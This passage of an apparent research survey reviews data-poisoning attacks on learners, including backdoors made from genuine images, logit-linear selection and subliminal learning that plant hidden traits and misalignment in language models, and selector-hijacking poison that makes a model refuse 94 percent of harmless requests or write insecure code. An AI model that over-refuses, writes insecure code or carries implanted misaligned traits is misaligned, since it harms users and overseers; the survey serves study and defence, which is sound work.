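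The same reasoning applies to other learners with a convex loss and no penalty on their parameters. Such a learner can settle on a target θ* only if some set of weights, not all zero, makes the genuine gradients at θ* cancel. For the mean learner and a target of 1.2, every gradient is positive, so they cannot cancel. A learner that fits a line through the origin is similarly limited, because its slope is a weighted average of the slopes y/x that the examples would give individually. If the data are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), every example gives a slope of 1, so reweighting cannot change the result unless the attacker deletes every example.

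Harm through reweighting therefore depends on the genuine examples disagreeing with each other. They can disagree because of noise, exceptions, or variety that the model is too simple to capture. The attacker is in a similar position to the teacher with a low pool volume, who cannot steer the learner in directions that the pool doesn't cover. This protects the learner less than it might appear to, because real data are seldom as tidy as three points on a line.

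### Deleting the neighbors of a target

An attacker can mislead a learner by deleting training examples, even if the learner fits every example perfectly, because it still has to guess the labels of inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose a learner gives each input the label of its nearest training example. The training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, labeled negative up to 50 and positive from 51. The learner correctly classifies 48.4 as negative. If the attacker deletes the five examples from 46 to 50, the nearest remaining example is 51, so the prediction becomes positive. The boundary moves only from 50.5 to 48, so the learner now gets about 2.5 percent of inputs wrong. To change the prediction for 25.4 by deletion, the attacker would have to remove all 50 negative examples.

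Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, tested attacks that change a single prediction only by deleting training examples. They limited the number of deletions to the square root of the number of training examples, which meant deleting 20 of 400 images in the tests on handwritten digits. One method deletes the target's nearest neighbors that don't have the label the attacker wants, much as in the example above. The most effective method against a known learner searches many possible sets of deletions and compares them using the learner itself.

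When the attacker knew the learner's exact configuration, the search changed the targeted prediction of a small neural network in every trial on the digits. It succeeded 80 percent of the time against a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. On simulated two-dimensional points, it succeeded 85 to 99 percent of the time against four kinds of learner, but only 58 percent of the time against naive Bayes. Naive Bayes summarizes each class by the averages and spreads of its features, so a local gap presumably matters less to it, although the search succeeded against it every time on the digits.

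The models' overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these tests. Barash and colleagues give a reason in a theorem about a simplified learner. The attack leaves out examples with the true label from a region around the target, and the added error is at most the share of inputs that belong to the part left out. The theorem also requires the region to contain enough genuine examples with the attacker's label, because the learner infers the wrong answer from them.

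These results show that an attacker can cause a chosen error in a single prediction without any false example, at least on small training sets. However, the attacker's budget was five percent of the digits, which is five times the share that Xu and colleagues' attackers could alter on CIFAR-10.

### The same examples in a harmful order

The weighted loss ignores the order of examples, which matters only to a learner that updates as it receives them. Suppose a learner starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way toward each value it receives. If it receives the 50 −1s and then the 50 +1s, it ends at 0.99. If the same 100 values alternate, finishing with a +1, it ends at 0.05. A learner that instead shrinks its step to 1/t at step t computes the exact average and ends at 0 in any order, so the attacker's power over the first learner comes entirely from its learning rate.

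The rearrangement of whole batches described earlier was the mildest of several ordering attacks by Shumailov and colleagues. In others, the attacker moved individual examples between batches, sorting them in various patterns by how badly a model predicted them. This made the batches unrepresentative of the dataset, so their gradients no longer approximated the gradient of the whole dataset. The image classifiers fell to roughly random guessing for almost all of the training. For a classifier of news texts, three of the four sorting patterns reduced accuracy from 91 percent to between 57 and 66 percent. Disruption can also outlast the attack. In one test, a network was still about 3 percent behind 90 epochs after a single badly ordered epoch early in training.

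Shumailov and colleagues then planted a backdoor without putting the trigger in any training image. Their method works because a learner's update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and very different batches can have similar gradients. The attacker calculates the update that images with the trigger and a false label would cause, then looks for genuine, correctly labeled images that cause nearly the same update.

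With full access to the model, this attack made a CIFAR-10 classifier give the attacker's label to 91 percent of test images that carried the trigger, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target labels. An attacker who put the trigger into the training images reached over 99 percent, and ordinary training gave 11 percent, about the same as chance. Accuracy on normal images stayed within about a point of ordinary training. The success rate fell to 69 percent when the batches grew from 32 images to 128, and a different trigger, made of nine white lines, worked only 34 percent of the time.

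Shumailov and colleagues present the backdoor as an effect of order alone, but they classify it among attacks that replace batches, in which some examples can repeat and others never appear. It is more accurate to call it a reweighting attack in which the attacker can change the examples' weights at every step. This gives the attacker considerably more freedom, because there need not be a single set of weights under which training would settle on the backdoored model. The attacker only needs a series of genuine batches that push toward that model. According to Shumailov and colleagues, a larger dataset makes such batches easier to find because it offers more images.

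In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, here 9,973, and varied only the order of the training examples. The training set covered 0.3 percent of the possible inputs. With a new random order in every epoch, the network reached a test accuracy of 0.30 percent after 5,000 epochs. With two orders that stayed the same in every epoch, it reached 99.5 percent, in 487 epochs for one and 659 for the other. One of these fixed orders was random. A fourth order, designed to obstruct learning, prevented it entirely.

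LeDoux's explanation relies on the order-dependent term described earlier, to which each training step contributes. If these contributions point in random directions, their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, but if they point the same way, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the sum would be 100 units in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Because ordinary shuffling failed on the same task, the experiment is better evidence that a teacher can benefit from choosing the order than that an attacker can use order to do damage. It also tested only one very regular problem, and order may matter much less on other tasks.

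Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, found a much smaller effect on handwritten digits. Their attack exploits a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens on every example, the neuron receives no gradient and may stop learning for good. The attacker, who knew the model, chose 100 of the 60,000 training images to come first to push neurons toward this state. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04 percent, versus 95.93 percent in normal training. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, and putting 50 images first did less damage than putting 20 first, so some of the difference could be chance.

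In the same study, adding 200 synthetic images did far more harm than putting genuine examples in a bad order, though the bad order covered less than 0.2 percent of the data. Most of the attacks with synthetic images left accuracy at about 86 to 88 percent, even though the learner shuffled the data.

### Selecting for a trait that no example mentions

An attacker who only publishes data cannot rely on the order of the examples, since the victim will probably shuffle them. The attack has to work through the choice of examples alone. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that a choice among ordinary examples can give a language model a trait that none of those examples mention.

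Their method, logit-linear selection, works on preference data. Each item is a prompt with two responses, one of which somebody has marked as better. A model trained on such pairs learns to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The attacker describes the desired trait in a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. It might tell the model to love elephants, for example. A selector model then gives each pair the score

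[log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here p is the user's prompt, r⁺ and r⁻ are the better and worse responses, and s is the system prompt. The score is positive if the system prompt raises the probability the selector assigns to the better response relative to the worse one. Suppose both responses are about tax returns, and the selector assigns them equal probability without the system prompt but makes the better one 10 percent more likely than the other with it. The score is then log 1.1, or about 0.095. The attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and the victim trains on them without the system prompt.

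The explanation for why this works begins with an assumption about language models. Imagine a table with a row for every system prompt, a column for every combination of prompt and response, and a log-probability in every cell. The assumption is that the table has approximately low rank, which means that two lists of numbers, one for the row and one for the column, are enough to reproduce any cell:

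log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

The lists have around 10,000 entries, which is very few for a table of this size. In the talk *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the method's inventors, cites measurements on several modern models that support the assumption. The pattern is absent from untrained models and develops early in training.

Under this assumption, the instruction to love elephants corresponds to a direction v, the difference between φ with the instruction and φ without it. Each preference pair also has a direction d, the difference between ψ for the better response and ψ for the worse one. The score is approximately the inner product of v and d. If we also assume that fine-tuning mostly changes φ and leaves ψ alone, then training pushes the model's φ along the sum of the chosen pairs' directions. Each of these directions points at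 least slightly along v, so their sum does too, and training moves the model toward where the instruction would have put it.

Each pair may contribute very little. Suppose every d has length 1, with a component of 0.05 along v and the rest in a random direction. Over 100 pairs, the components along v add up to 5, while the random parts largely cancel, totaling about 10. Over 10,000 pairs, the components along v add up to 500 and the random parts to only about 100, so the sum points almost exactly along v. A random subset would show no consistent movement along v, because its pairs would be as likely to point against v as along it.

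The mean learner behaves in much the same way. No single +1 moves the mean by more than about 0.01, but an attacker who keeps the +1s and drops the −1s can move it to 1. Here the score ranks examples by how much they would help the attacker, as the influence function does, but it doesn't require a gradient.

The calculation also suggests why preference pairs suit the method. If the leftover parts of the examples share a direction, that direction adds up too and can drown out v. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect this problem with ordinary fine-tuning examples, which tend to be less varied and to point toward some other behavior. For preference data, Shetty proves that training on the selected pairs changes the model's preferences in a way that correlates with the change the system prompt would have caused, provided the selector is close to the victim's starting model and the low-rank assumption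 is roughly right. The theorem guarantees the direction of the change, but the change may be too small to notice.

The experiments used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the selector, and took the pairs from Tulu 2.5, a standard collection for training helpful assistants. The researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pairs. For each animal they tried, they removed every pair that mentioned it. To make a model answer in a foreign language, they used only English pairs. They then gave the trained model 10 general-knowledge prompts, 100 times each, and counted the answers that showed the trait.

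*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that models acquired the preferences, replied in languages absent from the training data and took on other personas, including an evil ruler. One model trained to like elephants mentioned an elephant in its advice on household budgets. Some of the effects also appeared in models other than the one used to select the examples. Removing every mention of an animal may have left related content in the data, but the foreign-language replies are hard to attribute to such content because all the text was in English.

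Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to select for flattery and for misaligned behavior. Both traits became more common than in the original model and than in a model trained on a random subset of the same collection. The second comparison matters because training on any preference data might change a model's manner somewhat.

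Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect depends on how the victim is trained. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter freely, with low-rank adapters, which confine the changes to a few directions. Wherever the trait appeared, it was stronger with the adapters. They also varied a setting, β, that controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. Increasing β strengthened the trait, and when β was small, the trait did not appear.

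This is surprising, because a tighter constraint on the model should protect it. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints favor simpler changes, and that a general preference for elephants is a simpler way to fit thousands of pairs than a separate adjustment for each. The finding also fits poorly with the theory. Shetty mostly considers the limit in which β approaches zero, where the training objective is simplest, but Feng and colleagues saw no effect near that limit. An attacker who publishes a subset has no control over these settings and could fail because of them.

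The method has a limit similar to the mean learner's limited range. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, argue that the selected data amplify tendencies the model already has rather than give it new information. A model trained on English pairs can start answering in Spanish only because it learned Spanish earlier. On this account, selection could bring out a harmful persona that the model can already imitate, but it could not teach the model a fact or skill absent from its previous training.

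### When the owner's software assigns the weights

Many developers collect more instructions and responses than they need, score them all with an automatic selector, and train on the highest-scoring part. This amounts to giving each record a weight of 1 or 0. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one supplier tailors harmful records to score well. These records are newly written, so this is not an attack with genuine examples. But the supplier has no control over the weights, and the harm depends on the developer's selector keeping the bad records and dropping many good ones.

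One selector made poison meant to cause refusals of harmless requests six times as common in the selected data as in the pool. Without the tailoring, the poison was only about 20 percent more common. A model trained on the selected data refused 94 percent of harmless test requests, compared with none after clean training, and its score on a test of general ability barely changed. When the supplier provided only 1 percent of the pool, poison could still make up almost 11 percent of the selected data.

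No selector kept out every kind of harmful record. The one that favored the refusal records chose none of the records that taught insecure code. Another chose refusal records at slightly below their original share but raised the share of insecure code nearly sevenfold, and the resulting model wrote insecure code in more than half of the tests. Ren and colleagues had more success keeping only records that two dissimilar selectors both ranked highly, after auditing suppliers whose records the first selector chose suspiciously often. The selected data then contained no insecure-code records and a smaller share of false facts than the pool.

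The small-share argument from the previous section assumes that the attacker's share of the training data equals their share of the pool. This assumption fails when a selector chooses the training data, because the selector can pick the attacker's examples at a higher rate than the others.

### Access to the pipeline or only to the data

Some of these attacks work only from inside the victim's training system, while others need only data that the victim chooses to use.

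| Attack | What the attacker must control | Would an honest shuffle undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a target's neighbors (Barash and colleagues) | The contents of the training set | No |
| Rearranging or replacing batches (Shumailov and colleagues) | The software or storage that supplies each batch | Yes, if it also restores the original examples |
| Choosing the first 100 images (Li and colleagues) | The order in which training starts | Yes |
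| Logit-linear selection (Aden-Ali and colleagues) | A published subset that the victim trains on | No |
| Tailoring records to a selector (Ren and colleagues) | Some of the records in the pool | No |

An insider can delete examples from a company's own training set, and whoever compiles a public dataset can delete them before anyone else has seen it. Deletion from a public dataset fails if the victim has similar examples from another source. Logit-linear selection can fail in a similar way, because the attacker's subset comes from a larger collection, and a victim who trains on the whole collection gives every pair a weight of 1 again.

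To defend against attacks on the order of training examples, Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. A developer who shuffles with a trusted random number generator, and checks that each example appears as often as it should, would stop the attacks that need control of the batches. Neither measure helps if someone chose the subset of examples before the developer downloaded it.

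## Does the attacker need to know the learner?

A single example with a false label can move a gradient learner to the attacker's target in one step, but only if the label suits that learner. Suppose a learner predicts wx, uses squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, and starts at w = 0. An attacker who wants w = 1 can supply the example (1, 10), which raises w by 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1. To choose the label 10, the attacker has to know six things about the learner, and a mistake about any of them changes the result.

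| What the attacker must know | What the attacker missed | Output for input 1 (the attacker wants 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Features: the numbers that represent an input | The learner doubles every input | 4 |
| Model family: the kind of function the learner fits | The learner also fits a constant | 2 |
| Loss | The learner uses absolute error, so every mistake gives a gradient of the same size | 0.1 |
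| Update rule | The learning rate is 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Current parameters | The slope is already 1 | 1.9 |
| Randomness, such as the order of the data | An ordinary example, (1, 1), comes first | 1.09 |

The last three matter much less if the learner trains until it converges and its loss has a single minimum, because it then reaches the same model whatever they are. To attack a batch learner like Mei and Zhu's wine classifier, the attacker needs to know the features, the model family and the loss, including any penalty, but not the update rule.

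### Hiding one thing at a time

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't capture these distinctions. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, point out that one earlier "black-box" attacker knew all the victim's features, while another had only the raw data. Their FAIL model instead describes an attacker along four dimensions. Three are kinds of knowledge, covering the features the attacker can read (F), the learning algorithm (A) and the training instances the attacker has (I). The fourth, leverage (L), is a kind of power, meaning the features the attacker can change.

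To compare the dimensions, Suciu and colleagues designed an attack that makes a classifier misclassify one chosen input. The attacker cannot choose labels, but can add training examples that resemble this input and actually belong to the class the attacker wants it assigned to. The attacker judges when there are enough examples by using a stand-in model, trained with whatever knowledge is available. The two victims were a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps from 545,333 features and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

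| What the attacker does not know | Success against the malware detector | Success against the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 50% | 70% |
| About 40% of the features | 12% | 63% |
| 80% of the app features, or 66% of the pixels | 3% | 71% |
| The training algorithm, or the network's depth | 33% | 65% |
| The SVM's settings, or the network's width | 35% | 67% |

Hiding features protected the malware detector far better than hiding the algorithm did. This suits security firms, which often keep some features secret even if competitors can guess their algorithm. Hiding features also misled the attacker, who, with only a fifth of them, would have estimated from the stand-in that 79 percent of the attacks had worked, when the true figure was 3 percent.

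Secrecy of any kind gave the image network almost no protection, but the test of hidden features was mild. The hidden pixels formed a frame around the edge of each picture, and Suciu and colleagues suggest that the edges carry less information specific to one image. Hiding the middle might have protected the network better.

Because of randomness in training, even the fully informed attacker succeeded less often than its own tests predicted. On the image network, its success rate was 78 percent in those tests but 70 percent in the real attack. The researchers traced the gap to software that processed the examples in an unpredictable order, so that two training runs on the same data gave slightly different networks.

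Full knowledge did not help much when the attacker had little leverage. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, partly from Twitter posts. The attacker knew everything about the system but could influence only the Twitter features, and succeeded 6 percent of the time. Against a system that predicts data breaches, an attacker with broad leverage succeeded 63 percent of the time, and one with little leverage 5 percent.

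### Teachers who cannot see the parameters

Work on machine teaching offers a way to measure what ignorance costs, because the omniscient teacher provides a baseline. In their 2017 paper, Liu and colleagues also describe a surrogate teacher, who sees the learner's outputs but not its parameters. This teacher knows how difficult an example is, since for a linear model the size of the gradient depends only on the output, the label and the input. But its usefulness depends on the gap between the current and target parameters, which the teacher can't see. The surrogate teacher therefore replaces usefulness with a quantity that outputs do reveal, and picks the example that minimizes

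η² × difficulty − 2η × (learner's loss − target model's loss)

For a convex loss, the difference in losses is never larger than the true usefulness, so this teacher errs on the side of caution. (The word "surrogate" refers to the substitute formula. This teacher does not train a stand-in model.)

With squared loss and honest labels, the difference in losses is exactly half the usefulness. Suppose the one-dimensional learner starts at w = 0 with η = 0.1 and a target of 3. If any input is allowed, the omniscient teacher picks an input of about 3.16, and the learner reaches the target in one step. The surrogate teacher picks about 2.24, which takes the learner only halfway. But if every input must have length 1, as in the earlier 10-dimensional case, halving the usefulness of every example does not change which one is best, so the surrogate teacher needs the same 22 examples as the omniscient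 teacher.

An SVM is harder to teach this way. Its hinge loss is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1, so the target model's loss is the same however far beyond that margin it places the example. Suppose the learner's margin is 0 on two examples, and the target's margins are 1 and 5. The examples' usefulness is 1 and 5, but the difference in losses is 1 for both. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogate teacher did poorly with an SVM when it also had to use different features from the learner's, and they suspect the cause is this loose estimate of usefulness.

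The imitation teacher uses only its own features. It keeps a copy of the learner, compares the copy's output with the real learner's on each example, and corrects the copy with a gradient step. If the real slope is 1.2 and the copy's is 0, their outputs for the input 2 are 2.4 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the copy's slope rises to 0.48, which closes 40 percent of the gap between the slopes. The teacher then chooses the next example as an omniscient teacher would, treating the copy as the learner.

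On handwritten digits, the imitation teacher was nearly as fast as the omniscient one, even though it and the learner used different random projections of the pixels. On the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, it was somewhat slower than the omniscient teacher but still much faster than random examples. It also sped up all three learners in the simulations, including the SVM. These comparisons rest on learning curves, so they give no single figure for how much slower the imitation teacher was.

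### The price of examining the learner

In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018), an active teacher knows the learner's loss and optimization method but not its features or parameters. The teacher gives the learner exams, asking for predictions on chosen inputs, and uses the answers to reconstruct the learner's parameters in terms of the teacher's own features.

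If the learner reports its exact output, or a probability that the teacher can convert back into one, a model with d parameters takes d questions. With two parameters, for example, the outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the parameters themselves. If the learner reports negative outputs as zero, 2d questions are enough. If it gives only a yes-or-no label, the number grows roughly as

d² × log(1/ε)

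where ε is the error the teacher will accept. The teacher must also know the overall length of the parameter vector, because doubling every parameter leaves all the yes-or-no answers unchanged.

The active teacher can even work out the learning rate by examining the learner before and after giving it one example. If the example (2, 6) has a gradient of −12 and raises the slope from 0 to 1.2, the learning rate must be 0.1.

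The total number of interactions depends heavily on how often the teacher has to repeat the exam. If the teacher's features are a rotation of the learner's, one exam at the start is enough, because the teacher can apply the update rule to its own copy from then on. In the 10-dimensional case, 10 questions and 22 examples make 32 interactions, compared with about 240 random examples. For other relations between the features, the teacher has to ask the same questions again at every step. Even if teaching still took only 22 examples, the teacher would have to collect 220 answers, for a total of 242 interactions, about as many as with random examples.

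In experiments with exact answers, the active teacher matched the omniscient one once the exam was over. With yes-or-no answers, it was slightly slower on simulated data. On the digits 7 and 9, it was ahead at first but fell behind later, as errors in the reconstruction began to matter. Liu and colleagues left the exam rounds out of the plots for yes-or-no answers, so these results show how well the active teacher taught after the exam, but not how many rounds it needed in total.

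Exams become more valuable when the learner is unpredictable. Liu and colleagues consider a learner that forgets, meaning that its parameters shift at random after every update. A teacher who knows the update rule perfectly but knows only the starting parameters gradually loses track of this learner. The active teacher can keep up by examining it again.

An attacker could examine a continuously learning recommendation system by generating fake clicks and watching how the recommendations change. But an attacker who publishes poisoned text months before a company trains on it has no learner to examine, and so has to rely on a stand-in for it.

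### The same attack with and without access

The ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues show that a stand-in model can work well. In the backdoor version, the attacker looks for genuine images whose gradients resemble those of images with a trigger. The paper's summary gives a success rate of 91 percent ± 13 with access to the model and 68 percent ± 19 without it. Those two figures come from different batch sizes, and the pattern is less consistent when the batch sizes are the same.

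| Images per batch | With access to the model | With a stand-in model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91% ± 13 | 56% ± 20 |
| 64 | 77% ± 17 | 49% ± 23 |
| 128 | 69% ± 21 | 68% ± 19 |

Access raised the success rate by about 35 percentage points at the smallest batch size but made no difference at the largest. Results varied widely across target classes, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. With the weaker trigger of nine white lines, access raised the success rate from 18 to 34 percent in batches of 32.

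For general damage, reshuffling with a stand-in model worked as well as reshuffling with access to the real one. The attacker only needs to know which images are difficult for the model, and the same images tend to be difficult for different networks. Even a small, old-fashioned network that could not learn the task well ranked the images accurately enough. The backdoor requires more knowledge of the model, because the attacker has to match gradients with respect to a particular network's parameters. In both cases, an attacker without access to the model still controls every batch, and that control compensates for the missing knowledge.

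In an omission attack, using a poor stand-in for the learner could be worse than using none. Barash and colleagues compared two methods. One searches by testing possible deletions on a model, and the other deletes the target's nearest neighbors without using a model.

| Data and learner | Search using the real learner | Search using a different stand-in | Nearest-neighbor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
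| Digits, small neural network | 100% | 27% | 45% |
| Digits, SVM | 82% | 15% | not reported |
| Simulated points, neural network | 88% | not reported | 65% |
| Simulated points, SVM | 87% | not reported | 48% |
| Simulated points, decision tree | 85% | not reported | 90% |

The stand-in for the neural network differed only in having 8 neurons per layer instead of 16, yet the success rate fell by 73 points. The search presumably found deletions that depended on quirks of one model's boundary that the other model didn't share. The nearest-neighbor rule removes evidence that almost any learner would use. It did 5 points better than the informed search against the decision tree, though a difference that small over 50 trials could easily be chance.

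Poison transfers better between similar learners. In the spam-filter experiments described earlier, poison computed on one linear filter did about as much harm to another linear filter. It did less harm to the small neural network, and poison computed on the network did much less harm to the linear filters. The image poison of Engstrom and colleagues fits the same pattern, keeping about 70 percent of its effect on a differently built network.

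*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) suggests that some poison hardly depends on the stand-in model. It considers a company that keeps retraining its malware detector on newly collected files. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but not the model or its private training data. The attacker alters malicious programs without breaking them and tests them on a stand-in trained on public data.

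When the company mistook the altered programs for harmless ones and trained on them, the share of malware it detected fell from 94.7 to 86.0 percent. The altered programs made up 2.85 percent of the data. When the same kind of files were added with correct labels, the detector remained stable, so the damage came from the false labels.

The stand-in predicted poorly which files would do the most damage. The most harmful alterations were the smallest, and they fooled the stand-in only 2.9 percent of the time. Larger alterations fooled it 35 to 51 percent of the time, but the retrained detector still caught about 93 percent of malware. Knowing the right features did matter for fooling the stand-in, since alterations calculated from the gradients of a model with different features succeeded just 0.3 percent of the time.

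The fall in detection may also overstate the damage. The poisoned detector used a stricter threshold for calling a file malicious, and its false alarms fell from 3.2 to 0.9 percent. Its ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones barely changed. Dolejš and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and did not test a fully informed poisoner, who might have done much better.

### Backdoors that work on almost any learner

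A simple backdoor needs even less knowledge. In BadNets, an early example, the attacker adds a pattern to some training images and gives them false labels. Shumailov and colleagues classify BadNets as needing no knowledge of the model. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used also worked on language models of very different sizes, without being tailored to each one.

For instance, the poison examples for the mean learner with a marker have the value 1, which is also the output the attacker wants when the marker is present. At any sensible learning rate, more training therefore moves the output closer to 1 without overshooting.

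The attacker with the marker demonstrates the desired behavior, but the false label of 10 at the start of this section is not the output that attacker wants. The label has the intended effect on only one learner, and a second step on the same example would take the slope from 1 to 1.9.

### Hidden traits and shared base models

Language models can learn traits from patterns in training data that nobody designed. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model was instructed to love owls and produced only sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on these sequences, a "student" model named owls as its favorite animal much more often. The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher produced computer code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher could also pass on its misalignment,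 even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect disappeared when the teacher and student did not share a base model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected a student with the same base, but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between different GPT models. This is good evidence that the numbers carry a pattern specific to one model, since a hidden reference to owls should affect any capable model.

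A linear sketch shows how a shared base could matter. Let a stand for the features of a question about favorite animals, and b for those of a request for numbers. Suppose that acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's parameters by a, which changes its output on the number request by ⟨a, b⟩. A student with the same starting parameters takes one step toward the teacher's output and moves by η⟨a, b⟩b. Its output on the animal question therefore changes by

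η⟨a, b⟩²

which is never negative. A student with a different base represents the same two requests by other features, a′ and b′. The part of its change that comes from the teacher's trait is

η⟨a, b⟩⟨a′, b′⟩

which can have either sign. Over thousands of number requests, the squares add up, while the mixed products largely cancel if the two models' features are unrelated.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result for neural networks. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough gradient step on the teacher's outputs for any inputs cannot move the student further from the teacher. The proof assumes a single step on unfiltered data with the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. In an online discussion, one of the researchers conceded that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict the results.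 Some traits, including a tendency to seek wealth, did not transfer.

To exploit this effect, an attacker would need to know which base model the victim will use and be able to run or fine-tune it. The attacker would not need to calculate gradients or know the learning rate. If the victim starts from a popular open model, the attacker might need to know only the model's name.

Logit-linear selection, which picks genuine preference pairs that favor a hidden trait, depends less on a shared base. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* contrasts it with ordinary subliminal learning because its effects carry over to different student models. One likely reason is that the pairs consist of meaningful text. Two models trained on similar books and websites probably agree somewhat about which of two answers an elephant lover or a flatterer would prefer, so in the sketch,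 ⟨a, b⟩ and ⟨a′, b′⟩ would tend to have the same sign. There is no such reason to expect them to agree about strings of numbers. Shetty's theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the selecting model is close to the victim's.

### Which goals need the update rule

An attacker needs to know a learner's update rule, and usually its current parameters, to move it to exact parameters in a few steps. The attacker needs the same information to plant a backdoor using only genuine images without the trigger, but can approximate it with a stand-in model. To reach exact parameters in a batch learner, the attacker needs to know the loss and its penalty instead of the update rule.

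An attacker who wants to change a single prediction using correctly labeled examples can't show the learner the wrong answer directly, so they have to know which examples the learner will treat as similar to the target, which depends on its features. An attacker who reorders examples to cause general damage needs only a rough idea of which ones are difficult. An attacker who can attach false labels to a trigger, or get malware accepted as harmless, doesn't need most of this knowledge because the examples themselves demonstrate the wrong behavior.

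The teaching view is therefore most accurate for attackers who have precise goals and few ways to state them openly. It overstates what other attackers need to know about the learner. Knowing the learner lets an omniscient teacher use fewer examples and steps, but an attacker who wants a backdoor may not need to reduce either.

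## Does the attacker need to see the training data?

An attacker who wants to raise the mean learner's answer should add values of +1, whatever the genuine values are. Seeing the training set first would tell the attacker how far the answer will move, but it would not change the best poison. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that seeing the data does help against some learners. It describes a case in which an attacker who has seen the data succeeds almost every time, with a budget that gives an attacker who hasn't seen it almost no chance.

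### Two games that differ in one step

The learner's task is feature selection, or working out which of many measurements affect an outcome. For example, it might search patient records for the genes that make a disease more severe. Deng and colleagues imagine a drug company that wants the learner to select an irrelevant gene, because this would help the company advertise a medicine.

They define what the attacker knows through two games, a device from cryptography. The data-oblivious game has three steps:

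1. The attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and the distribution of the data, hands over k poison rows.
2. A referee draws the training set from the distribution.
3. The referee runs the learner with and without the poison rows. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features.

The data-aware game swaps the first two steps, so the attacker sees the training set before writing the poison. Everything else is the same, including a limit on the size of each poison row.

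### One weak feature among many

The learner in both games is Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It chooses the coefficients θ that minimize

(sum of squared errors) + 2λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

and it selects the features whose coefficients are not zero. To see whether an unselected feature is close to being selected, take the model's error on each training row, multiply it by the feature's value in that row, and add up the results. As long as this score, α, lies between −λ and λ, the penalty outweighs the improvement in fit, and the coefficient stays at zero. An irrelevant feature has an average score of zero, but in any particular dataset it will line up with the errors a little by chance.

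A poison row with a 1 in one feature, zeros in all the others and an outcome of 1 or −1 moves that feature's score by 1 in the chosen direction. Getting the feature selected therefore takes about

λ − |α|

rows. If λ is 50, a feature with a score of 7 needs 43 rows and a feature with a score of 33 needs 17.

Now suppose that only one of 1,000 irrelevant features is weak enough for the attacker's budget, and the budget covers only one feature. An attacker who sees the data can compute all 1,000 scores, find the weak feature and win. An oblivious attacker may know that a weak feature exists, but each feature is equally likely to be the weak one, so a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

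In the proof, the weak feature arises by chance. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, λ is 50 and the budget is 20 rows. A feature is weak if its score is above 30 or below −30, which happens 0.27 percent of the time. The chance that at least one feature is weak is 93 percent with 1,000 features and 99.5 percent with 2,000. An oblivious attacker who spends all 20 rows on one feature also has to guess the sign of its score, so the attack works only 0.135 percent of the time, however many features there are. Spreading the budget over more features lowers the chance further. With 10 rows on each of two features, the attacker needs a score beyond 40, and the chance of success falls to about 0.006 percent.

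Deng and colleagues prove a theorem that holds for any budget and any two success rates, such as 1 percent and 99 percent. For each choice, there is a setting where Lasso very probably finds the right features in clean data, no oblivious attacker succeeds more often than the lower rate, and some data-aware attacker succeeds at least as often as the higher rate. To construct this setting, they make the penalty high enough to stop the oblivious attacker, then add irrelevant features until a weak one is almost certain to exist. Because they choose the setting, the theorem doesn't estimate the gap between the two attackers' success rates for a particular dataset.

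The data-aware attacker in this proof uses the same kind of poison row as the oblivious one, and looks at the data only to choose which feature to promote. Its advantage therefore depends on being willing to promote any feature. The drug company wants to promote one particular gene, so seeing the data would help it much less. In the example above, its chance of success would be 0.27 percent with the data and 0.135 percent without it.

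### How much of the data is enough

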